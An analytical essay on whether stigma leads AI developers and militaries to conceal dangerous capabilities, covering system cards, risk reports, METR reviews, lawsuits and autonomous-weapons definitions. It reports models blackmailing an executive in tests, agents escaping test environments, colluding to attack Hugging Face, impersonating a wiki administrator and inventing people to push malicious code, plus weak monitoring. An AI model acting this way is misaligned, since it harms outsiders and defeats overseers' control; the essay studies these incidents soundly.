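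Rival models behaved similarly. When Anthropic later ran a similar blackmail test on 16 models from several developers, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both blackmailed an executive in 96 per cent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its competitors had the same problem, but it also reported that its own model tied for the worst result.

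Most of the public alarm was nevertheless about Claude. If people had objected mainly to the behaviour, they should have been nearly as angry with Google. The stigma seems to have fallen largely on the company that looked for the behaviour and admitted to it, and that kind of stigma is the most likely to make companies stay silent.

But the alarm seems to have done Anthropic little harm, and none to its standing with investors. Around the time the clip spread, the company was reportedly seeking a valuation of $350 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that by late October the company had filed to sell shares to the public.

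### What Anthropic published next

Anthropic's system cards kept getting longer. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, was twice as long as the one for Opus 4. But length is poor evidence of candour, since a company can easily hide an awkward result in a long document.

Some of the most serious material moved into separate risk reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Bowman, the lead author, had deleted the post five months earlier. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks.

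Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, ran to 186 pages and had sections on unreleased models and on what the company had redacted. It raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company included much alarming information that it did not have to disclose. For example, it had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had let unmonitored agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) use sensitive resources. These admissions are better evidence of candour than a frightening test result, because a developer's carelessness does not make its model more attractive to buyers.

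Anthropic also reported harm to outsiders. On 30 July 2026 it announced that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems in three incidents. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected to the real internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found the incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test. Staff noticed in August, while gathering files to show METR, that the search had missed some transcripts. The files contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

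The fourth incident had been in Anthropic's files for about seven months, but nobody at the company knew about it, so the company wasn't hiding it. It was discovered because an outsider was about to read the files, which suggests that outside review can lead companies to discover incidents as well as disclose them.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, the model invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, less than three weeks before it released Claude Fable 5.2.

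These figures also show how easily a developer could avoid such a finding without cancelling the test, by running it only a few times. If each run had an independent 9 in 43 (21 per cent) chance of going wrong, a developer that ran the test five times would have a 31 per cent chance of seeing nothing unusual. With 20 runs, that chance would fall to about 1 per cent.

Anthropic's record therefore doesn't fit the prediction that condemnation leads to fewer disclosures. But the effect of condemnation is hard to separate from other factors. The models became more capable, so there was more to report, and the British institute would have published its findings whatever Anthropic did. Anthropic also presents itself as the careful company in its industry, so it earns praise for disclosures that might bring a competitor only embarrassment.

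Disclosure didn't solve the problems either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the summer's incidents partly on two faults in the company's models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic says it had described both in earlier system cards, but it went on building more capable models that had them.

### What METR saw that the public did not

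A company can publish a lot and still leave out the worst parts. Outsiders rarely see what a company leaves out. METR's reviews are unusually useful because METR has read unredacted versions of several of Anthropic's reports, including one on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the Opus 4.6 report generally clear, although Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version.

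METR (2026) was more critical of a section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought the section's evidence was inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". The miscount looks more like sloppiness than concealment, though it probably helped Anthropic's case.

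In October 2026, METR reviewed the August report's chapter on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and little to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

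The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. A company mainly concerned with its reputation would probably not have let METR tell the public that the withheld examples made Anthropic look worse. But few companies give outsiders this much access, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their private information.

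Anthropic redacted much more in November, when METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least knew that important evidence was missing.

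### What other companies leave out

Anthropic's competitors have sometimes released models without a system card. Fortune (2025) reported that critics had faulted both Google and OpenAI for late or missing cards. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model, or one of the most capable available. GPT-4.1 later blackmailed an executive in 80 per cent of Anthropic's test runs. Google, which described Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, published the model's card weeks after making it available to the public.

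In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI, and it published a card the following month. So failing to disclose also carries some stigma, at least among people who work in AI safety. The criticism was much milder than the reaction to the blackmail test, and few customers would have heard of it.

Shame may have had little to do with the late cards. The companies may have been rushing to release their models and not finished the paperwork or the testing. Green cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI gave testers less than a week to check one major model. Rushing leaves a company knowing less about its models, as embarrassment does.

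The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives each company a score out of 100 for what it discloses about its main model, including the training data, the computing power and the effects on users. The average score fell from 58 in May 2024 to 41 in December 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
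| Google | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 |

The average score fell partly because several open developers dropped out of the index between the two editions and several secretive ones joined. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell less, from 55 to 49, and the researchers had also changed some of the questions.

Anthropic had received the most criticism for a disclosure, yet it lost fewer points than Google, OpenAI or Meta. This is evidence against condemnation driving the decline, but it is weak because many of the index's questions are about ordinary business secrets. A company may say nothing about its training data because it fears copyright lawsuits or competitors copying its methods. IBM's score is high partly because it sells to large companies that want this kind of documentation, and its models are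 not among the most capable.

Models that a company uses but doesn't sell are even harder to learn about. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that its most capable model in mid-July was an unreleased model it called Model 2, which it rated slightly above Mythos 5 overall. Anthropic could have kept quiet about Model 2 without much risk, since no customer had used it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the risks from AI agents that they used internally. The study covered four of the largest developers for one month. At other times, and for other developers, the public depends on what companies choose to announce or what their employees leak.

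### OpenAI's wiki and its pause

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 include one that outsiders were bound to notice and one that they could easily miss, which allows a comparison. In July, many of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face could see the attack in its own records, and OpenAI disclosed it the same month.

The attack was bigger than people had assumed. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) summarizes an investigation by METR, which took no payment from OpenAI. METR found that 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that 700 of them had worked together on the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected that only a few agents had escaped.

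OpenAI's agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving their tasks. In late May, they began posing as one of its administrators, using an account name that replaced one Latin letter with an almost identical Cyrillic one. The public heard about this only in early September. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known many months earlier and failed to disclose it.

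The difference is consistent with companies disclosing an incident more readily when someone else is likely to. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack and good reason to publish it, whereas hardly anyone was reading the wiki. But these are only two incidents, and the attack was also far more serious, so OpenAI would have reported it sooner anyway.

OpenAI was more open later that autumn. After one of its research models gained limited access to the internet, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The press was reporting the pause by 26 September, and in November *Managing frontier AI risk* described it and OpenAI's new safeguards. Outsiders might never have discovered the model's brief internet connection or the pause, so this disclosure is better evidence against the silence view than the announcement about Hugging Face.

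By then, though, OpenAI also had something to gain from disclosure. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. A spokesman responded that OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models and would not resume without more safeguards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some of their training after the summer's incidents. Exposure may therefore have made the companies somewhat more cautious as well as more open, although a company whose agents have just attacked another firm has practical reasons to slow down even without public scrutiny.

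### Leaders' words in two lawsuits

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX's AI division and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued all four.

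The plaintiffs argue that the companies made an illegal agreement to compete less, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported for the Associated Press that the evidence includes the leaders' public replies to Amodei and a July statement in which senior staff at several AI companies complained of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

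Amodei had anticipated this problem in his essay, which suggested that the government issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell a chief executive to slow down if necessary but not to discuss it with rivals, even in public. If leaders followed this advice, people would hear less about restraint while the amount of restraint stayed the same. Outsiders can therefore also mistake silence for a lack of restraint.

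The other lawsuit came from people who want AI development to stop. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They asked a court in San Francisco to block new models under California's law against unfair business practices. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the nonprofits cite warnings by the companies' leaders, including Amodei and Musk, and recent incidents in which models escaped from tests.

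*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) gives examples of such warnings. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Musk said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". In court, statements like these can help show that a company knew of a danger and carried on. They raise L in the testing formula, the loss from a record of having known, although Amodei and Musk were giving opinions about the future, not reporting test results.

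Together, the suits give chief executives reason to avoid the whole subject, because one group of plaintiffs uses leaders' support for a slowdown against their companies and the other uses their warnings. Silence would protect the companies only partly, because the nonprofits also rely on incidents that other people witnessed and would probably have sued the largest developers whatever their leaders had said.

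Both cases were still at an early stage in December 2026, so it is too soon to know whether leaders will become more guarded. If they do, the cause would be litigation more than stigma. The subscribers in the antitrust case want better models sooner and don't think the companies' models are shameful.

### When danger is good publicity

Companies announce dangerous capabilities, which they would not do if those capabilities were deeply shameful. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview as a model too good at hacking for general release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of a model called Astra after internal tests showed it had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest on the company's scale (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly — 10 Aug–14 Aug 2026*, 2026). Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that the company was still planning a wide release.

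Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, thinks such announcements are promotion, and in *Dear AI Companies* he calls the practice "doom trolling". He was responding to an Anthropic report about AI that might improve itself beyond human control. He compares the report to Ford warning in a glossy paper that its pickup trucks may burst into flames, but adding that nothing can be done while less cautious carmakers exist.

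Newport argues that the companies are in the wrong whether or not they believe their products could cause disaster. If they do, they should stop making them and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

The companies usually answer that if they stopped alone, they would leave the field to less careful developers. Newport finds this absurd. It would be absurd from a carmaker, since one firm's restraint doesn't make another firm's trucks more likely to catch fire. But a competitor that takes the lead in AI might endanger everyone. The answer is also convenient for a company that wants to keep building, and outsiders can't easily tell whether its leaders believe it.

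The payoff model can include the value of publicity. With V at 60, S at 50 and a 20 per cent chance of exposure, a developer gets 10 by building openly and 41 by hiding. Suppose announcing a frightening capability attracts customers and investment worth 35. Building openly then yields 45, which is more than hiding yields, so the developer announces the capability. The public is better informed, but the developer has even less reason to give up the capability.

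Promotion explains some disclosures much better than others. A model that can break into almost anything is probably a very good programmer, so a warning about its hacking skill also advertises it to software companies. Banks and security firms may want the hacking skill too, to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Admitting to a miscounted answer in a staff survey, or to agents that nobody was monitoring, doesn't advertise a model in this way. Bowman also deleted the post about informing on users as soon as it began to spread, which is odd if Anthropic hoped the blackmail test would be good publicity.

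Stigma therefore seems to be weak for abilities that have legitimate uses and suggest general skill, and stronger for behaviour that makes customers distrust a product or its maker. A company whose model could defraud pensioners would find few legitimate buyers for that ability, so AI companies' openness about hacking is a poor guide to how they would handle such a finding.

Newport wants AI companies to behave like ordinary consumer companies, which explain the benefits of their products and say they don't intend to cause disaster. A company that followed only this part of the advice would have left the blackmail test out of its system card. Condemning all frightening statements would discourage honest warnings as well as cynical ones.

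### Shame, competition, security and lawyers

A company's reasons for withholding material are easiest to work out when someone independent has seen it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR had concluded it was plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. In November, Anthropic let METR publish this embarrassing conclusion but redacted the detailed evidence, which would have been more useful to a rival. Competition is a believable motive for those redactions, because a company acting mainly from shame would have tried harder to suppress the conclusion.

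Anthropic's motive for withholding examples from its August report is more ambiguous. Details of how its monitoring fails could help someone get around it, so security is a good reason to keep them private. But the examples were also unflattering, and a company protecting its reputation would withhold them too. The motives are easier to tell apart once the weaknesses have been fixed, because the security reason then largely disappears. A company that still refuses to publish the examples is probably protecting its reputation or its legal position.

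OpenAI's silence about the wiki is harder to attribute to competition or security, because rivals would have learned little from the news and attackers not much more. The public record doesn't show why OpenAI said nothing. Embarrassment is a reasonable guess, but OpenAI may also have been slow to understand what its agents had done, or its lawyers may have advised it to stay silent while it investigated.

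Legal advice is especially difficult to detect. Lawyers who handle cyberattacks often prefer a spoken briefing to a written report, and those who advise AI companies may well do the same. If lawyers keep a finding out of the files, it will not appear even in the unredacted documents that METR reads. Ezell and Bucknall list controlling who sees a result as one way companies manage information about risk, but a company can do this for any of these reasons.

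Stigma can also work through legal and commercial motives for secrecy. A lawyer worries about an embarrassing document partly because it would disgust a jury, and a sales manager worries that a competitor will show it to customers. A company could then honestly say that it kept a finding private for legal or commercial reasons, even though those reasons existed only because people thought the finding shameful.

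## What states disclose about military AI

Since 2012, campaigners have tried to make autonomous weapons as disreputable as landmines. Once someone launches it or switches it on, an autonomous weapon uses software to select and attack targets without further human decision. The campaigners started before such weapons were common, so they can't point to a fall in use like the one for landmines. That makes it harder to tell whether disapproval has slowed the development of these weapons or mainly changed how governments talk about them.

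### Fourteen years of talks

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and it helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. Two days after the call for a ban, the US Department of Defense signed Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive contains some cautious rules, but officials can't have written them in two days, so they weren't a response to the campaign.

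In 2014 governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or limit particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

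At the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had reported broad support. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. The United States wanted five more years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiations but left open whether the result would be binding.

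*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text weakened at UN talks. The chair had proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. By Friday night this had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, a draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions. Løvold publishes with Lex International, which wants a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that countries will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules.

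The United States stated its opposition openly. By the reasoning Bower and Price apply to denials about mines, this openness suggests that the stigma on autonomous weapons is still fairly weak. But no major power argued in Geneva that machines should decide whom to kill. The United States acknowledged that there was a problem and argued that existing law already covers it.

### Four definitions and one drone

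The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, so each government can choose its own. The choice matters for weapons such as the Harpy, an Israeli drone that several armies have bought. Its operator picks an area and the kinds of radar to look for. The drone then circles for hours, listens for radar signals and dives onto a radar it finds, without anyone approving that particular target.

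| | What counts | Does the Harpy count? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention | Yes |
| China | A lethal weapon that has no human control throughout its task, can't be stopped, attacks regardless of the target and learns in ways people didn't expect | No |
| Britain | No official definition; opposes weapons without suitable human involvement | Depends on what is suitable |
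| Red Cross | Any weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention | Yes, but limits would apply instead of a ban |

The American wording is broad and has barely changed since the 2012 version that FAS quotes. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, Breaking Defense reported that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the Pentagon can call the Harpy autonomous without having to give up similar weapons.

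China has combined a narrow definition with a strict rule. In 2018 it told the other CCW members that it supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, then clarified that it meant only their use, not their development. The five features it listed that year describe a weapon that commanders would not want, since it can't be stopped and attacks regardless of the target, so it might kill their own troops. The Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s, falls outside this definition because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn. China could therefore support its proposed ban and keep its Harpys.

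British officials said for years that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and didn't intend to develop any. Under a military doctrine published in 2017, an autonomous system had to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no machine could then usefully do. AI models now follow general instructions quite well, so software the Ministry of Defence could buy might meet that definition. By 2022 the government instead opposed weapons that lacked "context-appropriate human involvement". It later declined a House of Lords committee's request to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The ministry could say that choosing the search area and radar type is enough human involvement for the Harpy, a drone that finds and attacks radars.

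The Red Cross definition is as broad as the American one. It even covers mines, as a crude example, because the victim sets them off. But in 2021 the Red Cross proposed banning only those autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restricting the targets, places and times for which armies may use the rest. The proposal would ban a drone that targets soldiers but could allow one that targets radars, within those limits.

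### Building close to the line

Drone makers in Ukraine are profitably selling drones that fall just outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon. A pilot picks out a vehicle on a screen and the drone locks on. If jamming then cuts the radio link, software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. Under the American directive this is a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target.

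An army can automate much of its targeting by having software find the targets and send each one to a person for approval. An operator who gets 10 requests an hour has six minutes for each, while one who gets 600 has six seconds. In both cases a government could truthfully say that a human makes the final decision, although the second operator can do little more than agree.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that definitions of autonomous weapons focus too much on the drone, because the decision to strike may come from distant software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to hundreds of drones. CSIS wants the American definition to cover that software too, which would bring it under the directive's testing and approval rules. CSIS also wants the United States to field autonomous systems faster, so a government may adopt a broad definition without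 planning much restraint.

The terms also overlap. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons. A denial that uses one of these terms may be accurate without covering the other two categories. Myanmar's government tried a similar denial when it said its bombs did not meet the definition of cluster munitions.

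A line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons can still do some good if designers change a weapon to stay within it. An army that has a person approve each strike, and gives that person enough time to decide, has accepted a real limit. But outsiders who know only that a person approves each strike can't tell this army from one that gives the person six seconds.

### What governments publish

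The United States publishes more about its military AI than most countries. The directive is public, and in January 2023 the Department of Defense said its update reflected a commitment to being a "transparent global leader" on the subject. The same year, the United States launched a non-binding political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed.

Budgets are public too. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the request for the 2027 fiscal year was about $54 billion, 240 times as much. The increase shows how badly the Pentagon wants drones and the software that coordinates them, but not how many of those drones will choose their own targets.

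The US government was open even about loosening its rules. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Because the order was public, Gallego (2026) was able to question the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, a week later about what would protect soldiers and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force.

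Governments publish much less about whether the weapons work and what they have done. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether each new weapon would be lawful, but not to publish what they find. The United States hasn't joined it but reviews its weapons anyway, usually in private. The Pentagon also doesn't publish a list of weapons that senior officials have approved under the directive, although a 2024 law requires a yearly report to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

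States also publish few detailed test results. The public can read that American commanders must exercise appropriate judgement, but generally can't find out how often a given drone mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle.

States release even fewer records of how they use military AI. In 2026, Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* that the military said humans made the final decisions. Without records of how long those people looked at each target and how often they overruled the software, an outsider can't tell whether they reviewed each target carefully or for only six seconds.

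### A denial in Libya and a new command in Virginia

The most disputed case of autonomous weapon use comes from Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government had used drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, to hunt down retreating fighters in 2020. It wrote that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. News reports described this as perhaps the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people.

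The panel didn't explain how it knew which mode the drones were in, or say that anyone had died in an attack without an operator. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the Kargu couldn't select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, but its marketing had offered both autonomous and manual modes. By "autonomous", STM may only have meant that the drone could fly by itself. The company may also have found that autonomy appealed to army buyers but was embarrassing in public. Investigators could confirm from wreckage that somebody had used a Kargu-2, but probably not whether a person or the drone had chosen the target.

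There is more evidence from Ukraine, but it is not much more certain. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said it had examined a Russian drone called the V2U and found an onboard computer that let the drone search for and choose targets. Ukraine has an interest in making Russia look reckless, but the hardware is real. CSIS writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, but says in the same paper that nobody has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish. Perhaps the V2U can choose a target but can't plan a whole mission. According to ABC News, even activists say that armed drones that strike independently have appeared in only a few instances.

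If these weapons are still rare on both sides, technical difficulty probably explains it better than shame does. CSIS says that one small piloted drone takes three to six people to operate, and that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. An army short of soldiers and facing heavy jamming would gain a lot from drones that needed neither a pilot nor a radio link. CSIS also says that Russia feels few of the ethical limits that restrain Western armies. If those limits were the main obstacle, Russia should have deployed these weapons widely by now.

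The United States promotes autonomous warfare openly. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth unveiled the command on 30 September 2026 in a speech at a Marine Corps base in Virginia. The command's name suggests that the government does not consider "autonomous" a shameful word. Two months after the speech, the Pentagon issued guidance with deadlines for setting up the command, which the public learned about from *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

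### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon was more careful about a narrower category, weapons with no human involvement, in its dispute with Anthropic. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth ordered a new policy on 9 January 2026 on the terms that AI suppliers must accept. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons.

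In February, Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and didn't want autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. Those were the two uses Anthropic had ruled out, yet the Pentagon wouldn't sign a contract that prohibited them.

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company. According to a court order reproduced on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the company's refusal prompted this. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. A judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two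 votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October the company asked for a rehearing, which Morse thought the full court would probably grant (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The Pentagon may have refused the restrictions for reasons unrelated to autonomous weapons. A commander wouldn't want to argue with a supplier over a contract's meaning during a war. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company can decline the government's business but can't keep "a private veto over lawful operations" once the military depends on it. Or the Pentagon may have wanted to keep autonomous weapons as an option, even if its spokesman found that awkward to admit. Trump's order in June and Hegseth's new command make that more plausible but don't prove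 it.

Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons wasn't quite a taboo, since a taboo usually holds however well the technology works. Amodei said in February that these weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable for them.

The refusal kept Claude out of such weapons under Anthropic's contracts, but the Pentagon had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as the dispute came to a head. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits. If those limits hold, they would give some support to the idea that the disapproval affects the whole industry. Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, is a less encouraging case. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its work on the project after thousands of employees protested, but other companies took over. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven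 Smart System a permanent programme, and by then Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

Anthropic survived the loss of its contracts and filed for a share sale that autumn. A smaller company that depended on the Pentagon might not have survived. Such a company could sign the standard terms without voicing its doubts, or sign them and secretly train its model to refuse certain tasks. The Washington court thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block military functions. But punishing a company that states its limits openly makes secretly training a model to refuse more attractive to the next company. In its request for a rehearing, described in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warns that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

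In the earlier examples, developers were stigmatized for having a capability or admitting to it. In this case, a government penalized a developer for publicly declining to provide one. If a company expects campaigners to condemn it for building autonomous weapons and the government to blacklist it for refusing, it has a strong reason to say as little as possible.

### A weapon that an update can change

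A software setting may leave no evidence, unlike a mine, which leaves injuries and a casing for outsiders to examine. Suppose an army owns 10,000 identical drones whose software can choose targets, and it turns this function on for 500 flights. Investigators who collect the wrecks will find the capability in every drone, but they won't learn which ones used it unless they can recover and read a drone's memory. The army could also turn the function on in all 10,000 with one update, or remove it before an inspection.

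Military AI still leaves a few traces. A small attack drone needs a fairly powerful computer to recognize vehicles, and the V2U seems to have one. A drone that keeps chasing a moving target after jamming has cut its link is clearly steering itself, but its pilot may have chosen that target beforehand. If the target is chosen in a command system hundreds of kilometres away, as CSIS expects, the wreckage will look like that of an ordinary weapon.

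In the payoff model, this lowers both the chance of exposure and the cost of secrecy, since the army needs no separate factory. If the weapon is worth 60, the stigma 100 and the extra penalty for hiding it 20, as in the landmine example, but secrecy costs only 1 and the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, then hiding is worth 53. It was worth −41 when secrecy cost 5 and the chance of exposure was 80 per cent. The stigma would now have to pass 1,160 before the army gave the weapon up. No campaign is likely to create that much stigma, so the amount of public disgust that was enough against mines could fail here.

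Military officers could fairly say that they would keep all this secret even if nobody disapproved. An enemy who learns what a drone's software looks for can paint or cover its vehicles to fool the software. Armies protect the details of air-defence radars for the same reason, although radars carry little stigma. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme long before a treaty banned such programmes.

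The security explanation works well for test results and software settings but is less convincing for the public wording. Navies openly describe the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can find and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and have little need to add that a person approves each shot. But when officials discuss AI in strikes on people, they repeatedly volunteer that humans decide. That assurance gives an enemy no reason to worry, so it is probably meant for the public, and disapproval explains it better than security does.

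The yearly report to Congress offers a limited way to test whether information is withheld out of embarrassment or for military secrecy. Legislators can read classified material, so keeping secrets from an enemy is no reason to leave anything out of the report they receive. If a weapon that the report should have covered came to light some other way, embarrassment would be a more likely reason for the omission than military secrecy, though a narrow reading of "lethal autonomous weapon" would also explain it.

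## Rules that punish concealment and protect reports

A government that bans a dangerous AI capability also gives developers a reason to hide it. If a test result could stop a company from selling its model, managers will be tempted to keep that result out of their files. So it matters whether developers will still report a capability that people condemn.

Aviation suggests that rules can protect reports without weakening the stigma against misconduct, since schemes that protect pilots who report their errors haven't made drunk flying acceptable. A similar arrangement for AI would keep the ban on building or using the capability and add a separate penalty for hiding it. It would also promise developers that nobody could use a good-faith report against them, and it would send reports to a body with no power to punish.

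These parts depend on one another. In the payoff model, a developer with V at 60, S at 50 and a 20 per cent chance of exposure gets 41 by hiding and 10 by building openly. The extra penalty for hiding is now 20, and it would have to exceed 175 to make building openly the better choice. If outside inspections raised the chance of exposure to 60 per cent, the penalty would only have to exceed 25.

That makes the developer disclose the capability, but the developer still builds it. A heavier penalty for having the capability would discourage building, but it would always fall on a developer that disclosed and only 60 per cent of the time on one that hid. Raising that penalty therefore makes hiding more attractive relative to openness, unless the government also raises the penalty for hiding or protects developers that report.

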